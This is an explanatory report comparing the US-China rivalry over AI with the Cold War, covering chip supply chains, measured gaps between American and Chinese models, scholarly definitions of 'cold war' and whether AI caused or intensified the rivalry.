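# Does competition over AI produce a cold war between states?

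## The Cold War and today's competition over AI

Politicians, officials and scholars often call the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) a new Cold War. The original Cold War was the rivalry between the United States, the Soviet Union and their respective allies from about 1947 to 1991. The two superpowers competed through nuclear weapons, alliances, espionage, propaganda, embargoes and wars in other countries, but never fought each other directly. The contest over AI involves a different pair of states and a different kind of technology, built mostly by private companies.

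### The Cold War, 1947–1991

The United States and the Soviet Union were allies in the Second World War but disagreed over the peace settlement. By 1949 the Soviet Union had installed satellite governments in the parts of Eastern Europe that its army occupied. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, said his country needed loyal neighbours for its safety, but officials in Washington increasingly saw these moves as expansion. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1947 President Harry Truman asked for $400 million to support the Greek government, which was fighting communist rebels, and committed the United States to "containment", a policy of stopping the further spread of communism.

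Europe then split economically and militarily. Under the Marshall Plan of 1948, the United States gave Western Europe more than $13 billion for reconstruction. Stalin forbade the Eastern states to take the money, and in 1949 the Soviet Union set up a trading organisation for them, later known as Comecon. The United States and its allies founded NATO the same year, and the Soviet Union responded with the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Most European states now belonged to one of two alliances, each with its own economic system.

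Scholars of international relations call the number of leading powers in the world its polarity, and the Cold War is their standard example of a bipolar order, one with two. It was never perfectly bipolar. Communist China began as a Soviet ally, broke with Moscow by 1961 and came close to war with it over their border in 1969. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the Soviet Union faced the prospect of good relations between two powers hostile to it. Many former colonies joined neither side and took economic aid from both.

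Nuclear weapons made the rivalry unusually dangerous but helped keep it from becoming a direct war. The United States used atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing its own in 1949. Each side then built an arsenal that could destroy the other. They came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba. They fought through other states, or against each other's allies, in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in Vietnam until 1975, and in Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of 1979.

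The hostility rose and fell. In the 1970s, during a period of eased tension known as détente, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that limited their nuclear forces, the first in 1972. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended détente. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, allowed more political freedom. Revolutions swept the Eastern bloc in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without the United States having won a decisive battle or technological race.

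Technology mattered throughout the Cold War, and governments commissioned most of the important technology, often from universities. The rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 was a version of a Soviet missile designed to deliver a nuclear warhead. It is a clear example of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

### What states compete over in AI

AI is dual-use in the same sense, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder break in. Many economists also class it as a general-purpose technology, one whose effects spread through the whole economy. Electricity, the usual example, changed factories, homes, transport and medicine over several decades, and the countries that gained most were those that used it widely, regardless of who invented the generator. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, a state with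 the best models can gain less from them than a rival that uses slightly worse ones throughout its economy.

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, is the input governments watch most closely. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's predictions improve. Developers do this on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and they need more chips to run the finished model.

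No country makes these chips alone. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. ASML depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources that its subsidiary builds in California. The chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China has a chip designer in Huawei and a manufacturer in SMIC, but export controls bar both from buying ASML's most advanced machines. China has leverage further up the supply chain because it refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which electronics makers everywhere need.

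American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's AI compute, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the largest owners in China. Ownership does not fully show who uses the chips, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another. China has an advantage in electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, where new data centres often wait years for a grid connection.

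Skilled people are harder to assign to a side. Many researchers at American companies earned their first degrees in China, and both governments can influence, but not control, where they work. Data is even harder to assign, because developers on both sides copy much of their training text from the public internet, which no state owns. Scarcer data, such as company records and people's conversations with chatbots, belongs mostly to private firms, although governments can restrict its transfer abroad.

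Companies produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models (the most capable at a given time) of 2025, according to a commentary by Fudan University in Shanghai on the *AI Index*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. The American leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their Chinese rivals, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also private companies, though the Chinese state has more ways of directing them. In the early nuclear contest, the American and Soviet governments did not have to buy their weapons from companies that also sold the technology to the public.

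Which country leads in AI depends on the measure, according to a machine-written digest of the same Stanford survey published by Caixin Global (2026). The United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30 and had $285.9 billion in private AI investment. China led in research publications and in robots. Robots are a measure of use, which is how a general-purpose technology produces its benefits. Governments decide what their armed forces adopt, but they depend on commercial suppliers for much of it.

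### How far apart American and Chinese models are

In late 2026 the best American models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. But China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

In the most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He took an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the top proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before.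 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the proprietary models, so China led the United States in open-weight models by about three months.

Kimi's 93-day lag can also serve as an estimate of the gap at the frontier, because Kimi appears to be China's best model of any kind. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Alibaba's proprietary Qwen4-Max scored 43 on a related scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points less than Kimi. But the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better Chinese model had come out. The count also covers only public releases. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

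Other measurements show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison that starts in January 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, regardless of country.

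The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a US government body, arrived at about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method comes from the theory of school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities to results from 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 35 models, then rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93% of the time.

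DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI reproduced one of those results, so false reporting is not the obvious explanation for the short lag. The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which is a reason for some caution, although it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

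Artificial Analysis (2026), a private firm, found something similar when it released a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The new index gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are not public. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points on the old version and by 12 on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. One explanation is that developers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, tune their systems to public tests or train on leaked questions. But the new version also added harder scientific and programming tasks, which could have spread the scores out by themselves. Kimi did lead all models on one of the nine tests, which covers work in a computer's command line.

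The top rankings have since changed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated November 17, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor's 57 but behind Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was then at least 16 points behind the leader.

People who use the models notice less of a difference. On the website Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and the highest Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site. Under the Elo formula, voters should prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. The votes reflect taste, as IT之家 warns, and most everyday questions are easy for a good model.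 Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is newer and more capable than Kimi K3 but ranked below it.

A small percentage gap between Elo ratings is little evidence that the United States and China are level in AI, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. The top American and Chinese models differed by nearly 3% in the November Arena ratings, but adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink that percentage without changing any votes. The Caixin Global digest gives a similar gap of 2.7% for the spring of 2026.

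An average over many subjects may be the wrong measure for military purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks offensive hacking separately. In July 2026, it estimated in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in this area. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimates run from about three months to about eight, and the lower figure is newer. The difference is weak evidence that China closed five months of the gap between April and December, because Raschka's method gave short lags in earlier years too. It put DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind. The methods agree that China trails the United States by months, far less than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. The comparison with the bomb is loose, since a state either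 has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI models improve by degrees and the leader keeps advancing.

China leads in open-weight models partly because its companies choose to publish their models' weights. Alibaba released the weights of its earlier flagship models but not those of Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). If Moonshot and DeepSeek also withheld the weights of their next models, the United States could take the lead without improving its own models.

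## What makes a rivalry a cold war

A gap of a few months between American and Chinese AI models is evidence of close competition, but states can compete closely without being in a cold war. Scholars who describe the US-China relationship in similar terms still disagree about whether to call it a cold war, largely because they define the phrase differently.

### From Orwell to a general concept

Writers had applied the phrase "cold war" to some of Hitler's policies in 1938, according to Oxford University Press' *George Orwell and the origin of the term ‘cold war’* (2015), but George Orwell seems to have been the first to use it to describe the world after 1945. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* about ten weeks after Hiroshima, he argued that cheap, simple weapons such as the musket had helped ordinary people to rebel, while expensive, complex ones such as tanks and bombers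 made strong states stronger. Only three or four countries had the industry to build an atomic bomb, so he expected two or three "super-states" that could not conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb against each other, and would dominate everyone else. Each would be in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours.

Orwell's essay already contains two parts of later definitions of a cold war: fear of a weapon prevents direct war, and the super-states have little contact with one another. But he did not expect a contest of political ideas. He thought a self-appointed oligarchy would rule each super-state, whatever it called itself.

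The phrase "cold war" became widely known in 1947. Bernard Baruch, who had presented the Baruch Plan, used it in a speech in April. In September, according to AlliiertenMuseum's *Cold War*, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann began a series of fourteen columns under that title, which became a book the same autumn. The phrase does not appear in the columns themselves. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Origins*, Lippmann later traced it to *guerre froide*, a French term from the 1930s for a state of war without open war, though French lexicographers have disputed his account.

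Lippmann attacked containment, arguing in a passage from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Cold War* that American policy should concentrate on the Soviet army in the middle of Europe and leave aside ideologies and forms of government. He wanted both armies to go home. Nehring, in *The Cold War ... the forgotten impact of a war that didn't happen*, points out that Lippmann and Herbert Bayard Swope, Baruch's speechwriter, took a cold war to be a short phase, like Hitler's pressure on France in the 1930s. As the rivalry went on, the term's usual meaning came to include a long struggle between two ways of life. By 1959, Vice President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, were arguing in Moscow about whose system produced better kitchens.

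The British scholar Barry Buzan wants to make "cold war" a general concept. In Kot's interview *Barry Buzan*, he recalls that historically minded scholars immediately objected when he mentioned a "Second Cold War" at a workshop in Princeton. He says they reject the term because today's world does not exactly match the original Cold War. Buzan replies that no two historical events are identical, and that a concept tied too closely to one case is useless for theory.

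Buzan (2024), in *A new cold war?*, links cold wars to weapons of mass destruction, so that none could have existed before the twentieth century. In *A Third Cold War*, Buzan (2026) defines a cold war as a situation in which great powers think their political differences are worth fighting about, but fear all-out war more than they fear defeat or want victory. He contrasts this with a "cold peace", in which great powers distrust each other but do not think their differences are worth a fight, and so refrain from sabotage and proxy wars (wars fought through other states or armed groups).

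Ideology, trade and the number of sides can all vary under this definition. Buzan counts three cold wars. The First lasted from 1947 to 1989 and was followed by a cold peace from the early 1990s to 2014. The Second began that year with Russia's attack on Ukraine and soon centred on the United States and China. In his view, the Third replaced it in 2025, when Donald Trump's second administration turned against US allies and the great powers began to make and drop alignments as it suited them.

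Buzan's definition can be applied to different periods, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because nobody can observe whether leaders would have fought if they had been less afraid. It also fits the start of the original Cold War badly, because until the Soviet test of 1949 only one side had the weapon that supposedly made victory impossible for both. And if alignments can be rigid in one cold war and fluid in the next, the label is little help in predicting what third countries will do.

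### The dispute over a "new Cold War"

The American historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis define a cold war more loosely than Buzan does, as any long international rivalry, whether or not it later becomes open war. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the “New Cold War” Forget the “First Cold War”* quotes their view that such rivalries are "as old as history itself". Brands and Gaddis accept that the United States and China are in a cold war, but reserve the capitalized term "Cold War" for the American–Soviet struggle, because its adversaries and issues belonged to a particular time.

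If a cold war is just a long rivalry, almost everyone can agree that the United States and China are in one, but the phrase adds little to "rivalry". An essay on the academic website E-International Relations makes this objection, noting that the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe competed for decades without anyone calling it a Cold War. The essay defines a cold war more narrowly, as a clash between irreconcilable universal ideologies without direct war.

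Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, called the rivalry between the United States and China "Cold War II" in an interview with the institution. He compared the name to that of the Second World War, which people accepted because the war resembled the First closely enough. He considers China a more formidable opponent than the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy peaked at 44% of the size of the American one, whereas China's overtook it in 2014, after adjusting for price differences. Ferguson also thinks that trade, travel and electronic networks give China far better opportunities for spying than Soviet agents had.

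At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Ferguson said that a new cold war had begun in about 2018. He argued that the world has only two technological superpowers and that their ideologies clearly differ. He called the comparison with the first Cold War a rough approximation, mainly because the United States and China trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. He assumes that two rivalries can share a name if their main features match. His example of the world wars supports this less well than he suggests, because both were plainly open wars among most of the great powers, whereas scholars dispute what cold wars have in common.

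Odd Arne Westad, a historian at Yale University, opposes calling the rivalry between the United States and China a cold war, but he accepts many of the similarities. In *The Sources of Chinese Conduct* (2019), he wrote that China, like the Soviet Union, was seeking predominance in a region vital to the United States, and that its Communist Party internally described America as an enemy. He estimated that China's economic power relative to America's was two or three times what the Soviet Union's had been.

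Westad's main premise is that ideology and a two-sided world system made the Cold War what it was. Soviet leaders believed that communism could not be safe until capitalism had lost everywhere. He sees the Chinese Communist Party as a nationalist party that wants to stay in power and dominate its region, which it can do without defeating the American system of government. Power was also spreading to more countries, and exports to the United States and elsewhere accounted for about a third of China's growth. In Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), he says that irritation with the Cold War comparison led him to write his latest book, which compares the present with the years before 1914.

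Thomas Christensen, a political scientist and former American diplomat, reaches a similar conclusion in *No New Cold War* (2020) by asking what made the Cold War so violent. He names three elements that he found missing between the United States and China: a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs and opposing alliances. Ideology gave each superpower friends in distant regions, and the two alliances met along land borders such as the one between North and South Korea. A local war in such places could draw in both superpowers. Because these elements are missing today, he expects the US-China rivalry to remain mostly at sea in East Asia, where clashes may be more frequent but are easier to contain.

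Christensen's evidence on ideology includes a December 2017 speech in which Chinese leader Xi Jinping said China would not export its model or ask other countries to copy it. A leader's denial is weak evidence by itself, but Xi was addressing political parties from around the world, and Christensen notes that this would have been a good occasion to recruit followers. Christensen also argues that Washington could not start a cold war by declaring one, because the original Cold War arose from the choices of many states.

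Ferguson and Westad agree that the American and Chinese economies are far more closely connected than the American and Soviet ones were. Ferguson treats this as a difference between two cold wars, and Westad as a reason not to use the term, so more data on trade would not settle their disagreement. Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether China is promoting its political system abroad or whether opposing alliances are forming, and the answers can change. Westad's 2019 essay and Christensen's paper predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the first sweeping American limits on chip sales to China, both in 2022.

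The supporters' evidence is also dated. Robin Niblett, a former director of the London institute Chatham House, argued in 2024 that the world had entered a new Cold War. Oxford Political Review's *The Cold War Trump Won't Play* (2026) notes that Trump has since complicated that view by threatening Greenland, an ally's territory, while still treating China as a strategic threat.

Whether a rivalry is a cold war is a separate question from how dangerous it is. The Alexander Hamilton Society's survey cites the political scientist Dale Copeland, who found that the risk of war depends both on how much states trade now and on what they expect from future trade. Leaders who expect a rival to cut off vital goods may decide to fight before it does. Japan's reaction to the American oil embargo of 1941 is the standard example. If Copeland is right, a rivalry could become more dangerous as close economic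 ties break down, a possibility Christensen's argument does not allow for.

Some critics object to the label because of its effect on policy. Defense Priorities' *Dropping the Cold War Framework in U.S.-China Competition* (2024) argues that even the lower-case "cold war" reminds officials of the Soviet case and tempts them to reuse the strategies used then. Buzan concedes that the term could help create the hostility it describes, but thinks the gain in clarity is worth the risk.

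### Five tests

This report combines these definitions into five tests. None of the scholars above uses the list as a whole.

1. Each side treats the other as its chief threat across many fields.
2. Fear of the cost holds back direct war.
3. The two offer rival political models.
4. Their economies and alliances are largely separate.
5. They compete through third states, arms, spying and propaganda.

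The test of restraint comes from Orwell and Buzan, and the tests of rival models and separation come from Westad and Christensen. The chief-threat test narrows Brands and Gaddis's idea of a long rivalry, which would otherwise include almost any pair of competitors. The superpowers fought the Cold War through indirect competition, and Buzan uses the absence of such competition to identify a cold peace.

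A good test for a cold war should give different results for different kinds of rivalry. Britain and Germany were rivals before 1914 and then went to war, while the United States and Japan remained allies despite their rivalry in the 1980s. The other two cases are the United States and the Soviet Union in 1950, when the Cold War was intense, and in 1975, during détente. Several of the results below depend on judgement.

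| Test | Britain and Germany, before 1914 | United States and Japan, 1980s | United States and Soviet Union, 1950 | United States and Soviet Union, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief threat | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restraint through fear | No | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Rival models | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Separate economies and alliances | Alliances only | No | Yes | Mostly |
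| Indirect competition | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |

### How the tests sort past rivalries

By the chief-threat test, the rivalry between the United States and Japan in the 1980s was not a cold war. Polls late in the decade found many Americans more worried about Japan's economy than about the Soviet armed forces, and in 1987 President Ronald Reagan put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronic goods in a dispute over chips. The two countries also competed in AI. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, and the Pentagon's research agency started a large AI programme the next year. But the hostility never spread far beyond trade and technology. American troops were defending Japan throughout, and both governments regarded the Soviet Union as the main military danger.

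Britain and Germany before 1914 only partly meet the test of being each other's main opponent. British naval planners came to see Germany as their most likely enemy, but German generals planned mainly for a war against France and Russia. Westad told the Stimson Center that Germans before 1914 worried about how fast Russian power would grow. In 1950, the United States and the Soviet Union were much more clearly each other's main opponent. By 1975 the Soviet Union also kept a large army on its border with China, but the United States was still the only country that could destroy the Soviet Union.

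The test of restraint separates Britain and Germany from the two superpowers, but only with hindsight. Fear of the losses a war would bring was too weak to keep Britain and Germany at peace in 1914. An observer in 1913 could still have concluded that it was working, because the two countries had come through crises over Morocco in 1905–1906 and 1911 without fighting each other. As Westad describes the period, governments believed they could win a limited war between great powers without starting a world war. Applying the test therefore requires evidence of the losses leaders expect from a war, and much of that evidence lies in military plans and private papers that outsiders see only decades later. Years of peace prove little by themselves, because two states may avoid war simply because neither is considering one, as with the United States and Japan in the 1980s.

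In 1950 the restraint was only partial. From that November, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea, and Washington, which knew, kept quiet to avoid pressure for a wider war. The Soviet Union had only a few atomic bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities, so exhaustion after the Second World War probably did as much to restrain the two sides as fear of nuclear weapons. By 1975 each side had thousands of nuclear warheads. If the test required both sides to fear nuclear destruction, it would fit 1975 better than 1950, even though 1950 was the more hostile year.

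The Soviet cases differ from the others most clearly in having rival political models. Imperial Germany gave its parliament less power than Britain did, but both were monarchies with market economies, and neither was trying to convert the world to its form of government. Some American writers in the 1980s argued that Japanese officials ran a different kind of capitalism, but Japan was still a democracy and was not urging other countries to abandon the American system. By contrast, in 1949 the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, accused the West of seeking "the enslavement of foreign countries and peoples" (quoted in Westad). In 1975 Soviet leaders still expected communism to win, although they now said that it could do so without a war between the superpowers.

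Rival states can be separated by alliances, by trade, or by both. Before 1914, Britain and Germany were separated only by alliances. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy, and Britain had drawn close to France and Russia. But Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and Lloyd's of London insured many German merchant ships. Alliances and trade should therefore be assessed separately, especially since Christensen counts them as two different elements. In 1950, the American and Soviet blocs were separated by both. By 1975 the Soviet Union was buying American grain and selling gas to West Germany, but most trade still took place within each bloc.

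Indirect competition is the weakest of the five tests for a cold war, because it separates hostile rivalries from friendly ones but doesn't separate a cold war from the approach to a world war. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships, backed opposing sides over Morocco and worried about each other's spies. The British government set up its Secret Service Bureau in 1909, partly out of fear of German agents. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in similar ways in Korea in 1950 and in Angola in 1975. The test does exclude the American rivalry with Japan, in which the best-known spying case of the 1980s was commercial. In 1982 the FBI caught Hitachi employees buying stolen documents about IBM computers.

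None of the tests clearly separates 1950 from 1975, although the two years felt very different. In July 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and two weeks later both governments signed the Helsinki Accords on borders, cooperation and human rights in Europe. Stephanson (2025), in *The Way We Understand the Cold War Is Wrong*, argues that the Cold War ended in 1963, a view he says very few people share. In an earlier history of the term, he notes that politicians also declared it over at the height of détente. The five tests identify a type of rivalry but are poor measures of its intensity, so two rivals can hold summits and sign trade deals and arms treaties during a cold war.

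The criteria of rival models and separation did well in these tests partly because scholars took them from the Cold War itself, so the Soviet cases were almost certain to meet them. Buzan calls this way of defining the term a dead end for theory. But without these two criteria, the rivalry between Britain and Germany differs from that of the superpowers mainly in how much leaders feared a war, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to judge.

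Counting how many tests a rivalry passes would therefore be misleading. Two states could each be the other's chief threat, avoid direct war out of fear, and compete through third states. Their rivalry would pass three tests but could still fail the other two, and Buzan would call it a cold war while Westad and Christensen would not.

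## Whether AI causes the rivalry or is drawn into it

People who blame AI for a new cold war may mean that it created the rivalry between the United States and China, or only that it made an existing rivalry worse. A weaker view is that AI is one of many fields in which the two states compete, and that they would be rivals even without it.

Few scholars argue that AI created the rivalry. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comes closest, writing that AI "has produced" a barely controlled race between two superpowers. But a race in one technology is narrower than a rivalry, and Ferguson dates the new cold war from about 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, an analysis from Donald Trump's first term, treats AI as one contributor to a rivalry that was already growing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,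 who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke make a weaker claim. Writing in The Wire China in September 2025, they expected the two countries to compete in AI "as in other domains".

### What came first

In 2011 President Barack Obama announced that the United States would shift more diplomatic and military attention to Asia, a policy his officials called the "pivot". China's growing power was one of the main reasons. The breakthrough in neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, came a year later, so AI was not a main reason for the policy.

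| Year | Wider rivalry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The United States announces its pivot to Asia | |
| 2012 | China takes control of Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
| 2016 | A tribunal in The Hague rejects China's historic claims in the South China Sea | Google's AlphaGo beats the champion Lee Sedol at Go |
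| 2017 | The US National Security Strategy treats China as a strategic competitor | China publishes a national AI plan |
| 2018 | The two countries begin a tariff war | Writers start to speak of an "AI Cold War" |
| 2022 | China holds large military exercises around Taiwan | The United States restricts chip sales to China, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Each country puts tariffs of more than 100% on the other's goods | Trump's government publishes an AI plan called *Winning the Race* |
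| 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen | Trump says they agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI |

The rivalry was well under way before AI had much influence on either country's foreign policy. Even the US National Security Strategy of December 2017 gave AI only a few lines and listed it beside gene editing and nanotechnology.

AI became more prominent through a series of reactions. More than 280 million people, most of them in China, watched AlphaGo win in March 2016, according to Brookings. In July 2017, China announced a plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a world leader by 2030. Americans were not used to other countries announcing plans to overtake them, and an industry lobbyist described the mood in Washington as "hysteria". The US government screened Chinese investments more closely and prosecuted more cases of economic espionage, but these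 measures covered many technologies besides AI.

The dates rule out AI as the origin of the rivalry, but AI could still become an important cause of it. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Eastern Europe before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and nuclear weapons then changed how they competed. The more informative evidence is that the United States also competes in AI with Britain, France and South Korea, and competed with Japan in the 1980s, without any of these contests becoming a cold war. Competition over AI seems to turn hostile only between states that already distrust each other.

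Most disputes between the United States and China would remain without AI. The conflict over Taiwan dates from 1949, and the disputes over trade, the South China Sea and China's growing nuclear arsenal have causes other than AI. Some of the technological rivalry would also remain, because the two countries were already competing to supply the world's 5G mobile networks when Brookings published its analysis.

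Without AI, much of the pressure since 2022 would be missing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers worried first about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then, in 2021–2022, about China in particular. The first sweeping limits on chip sales followed in October 2022. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. If that forecast came true, a dispute about AI would have spread to the issue most likely to start a war. The record so far better supports the view that AI intensified an existing rivalry than the view that AI is just another field of competition.

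### Why second place might seem unacceptable

A more ambitious argument is that AI pushes the two countries towards confrontation whatever their earlier relations. If leaders believe that AI will decide which countries are powerful, and that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead, neither country can accept second place. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds this reasoning behind Washington's policy of developing AI as fast as possible while denying chips to China. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real but thinks the reasoning is incomplete.

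**AI and national power.** The strongest form of the argument depends on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let one state dominate all the others. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists ways supporters expect AI to provide this lead, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that could stop a nuclear strike, and huge swarms of drones. Most of these forecasts assume superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field.

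In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power towards the country that adopts them most widely. The usual theory is that a country rises by inventing the most important new products and profiting from them before others catch up. In Ding's account, the gains take decades to appear, and wide adoption depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

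Ding tests this on past industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, and Ding credits the spread of machine tools through American industry. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. In a separate article, Ding found that China ranked much lower on adopting technologies than on inventing them. He notes that observers of the early Cold War overrated Soviet technology because they looked mainly at invention.

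If Ding is right, reaching a new level of AI a few months before a rival brings little advantage. But he studies only a few cases, and they concern economic growth over decades. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's computer networks could be useful to a small military unit within weeks. AI might also spread faster than electricity did if it can help install itself, although it would still need chips, power and legal permission.

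Wide adoption of AI does not necessarily make competition friendlier, because countries can still compete to supply the technology. An American hospital loses nothing when a Chinese factory adopts AI, but Nvidia loses a sale if a third country builds its data centres with Huawei's chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

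Many American politicians talk as if AI will decide national power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The paper also quotes Trump's 2025 AI plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

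The Trump administration's actions fit this belief less well. Officials who expected a small lead to settle the world's future would be unlikely to let companies sell their rival chips that could help it catch up. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the administration advanced plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. One of its AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, also dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent as "a distraction".

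Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both speeches and concludes that Chinese leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The quoted passages show only that Xi wants China to lead in an important technology. Nothing in them implies that the winner would dominate permanently.

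According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect a permanent lead in AI think AI will eventually do AI research. The leader's better models would then speed up its progress, and the gap would keep growing. In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

A lead of a few months could matter if capability grows fast enough. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is always *t* months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(*t*/*d*) times the follower's. If the lag is six months and capability doubles once a year, the ratio is about 1.4. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would give a ratio of 64. This assumes that a shortage of chips or slow experiments would not limit the leader, and that the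 follower could not catch up by copying.

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. The cost of running a model of a given standard fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the American lead over China fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Public tests make the gap look smaller than it is once the best models approach full marks. Even so, estimates from 2026 put China only about three to eight months behind, which gives Anthropic's prediction little support so far.

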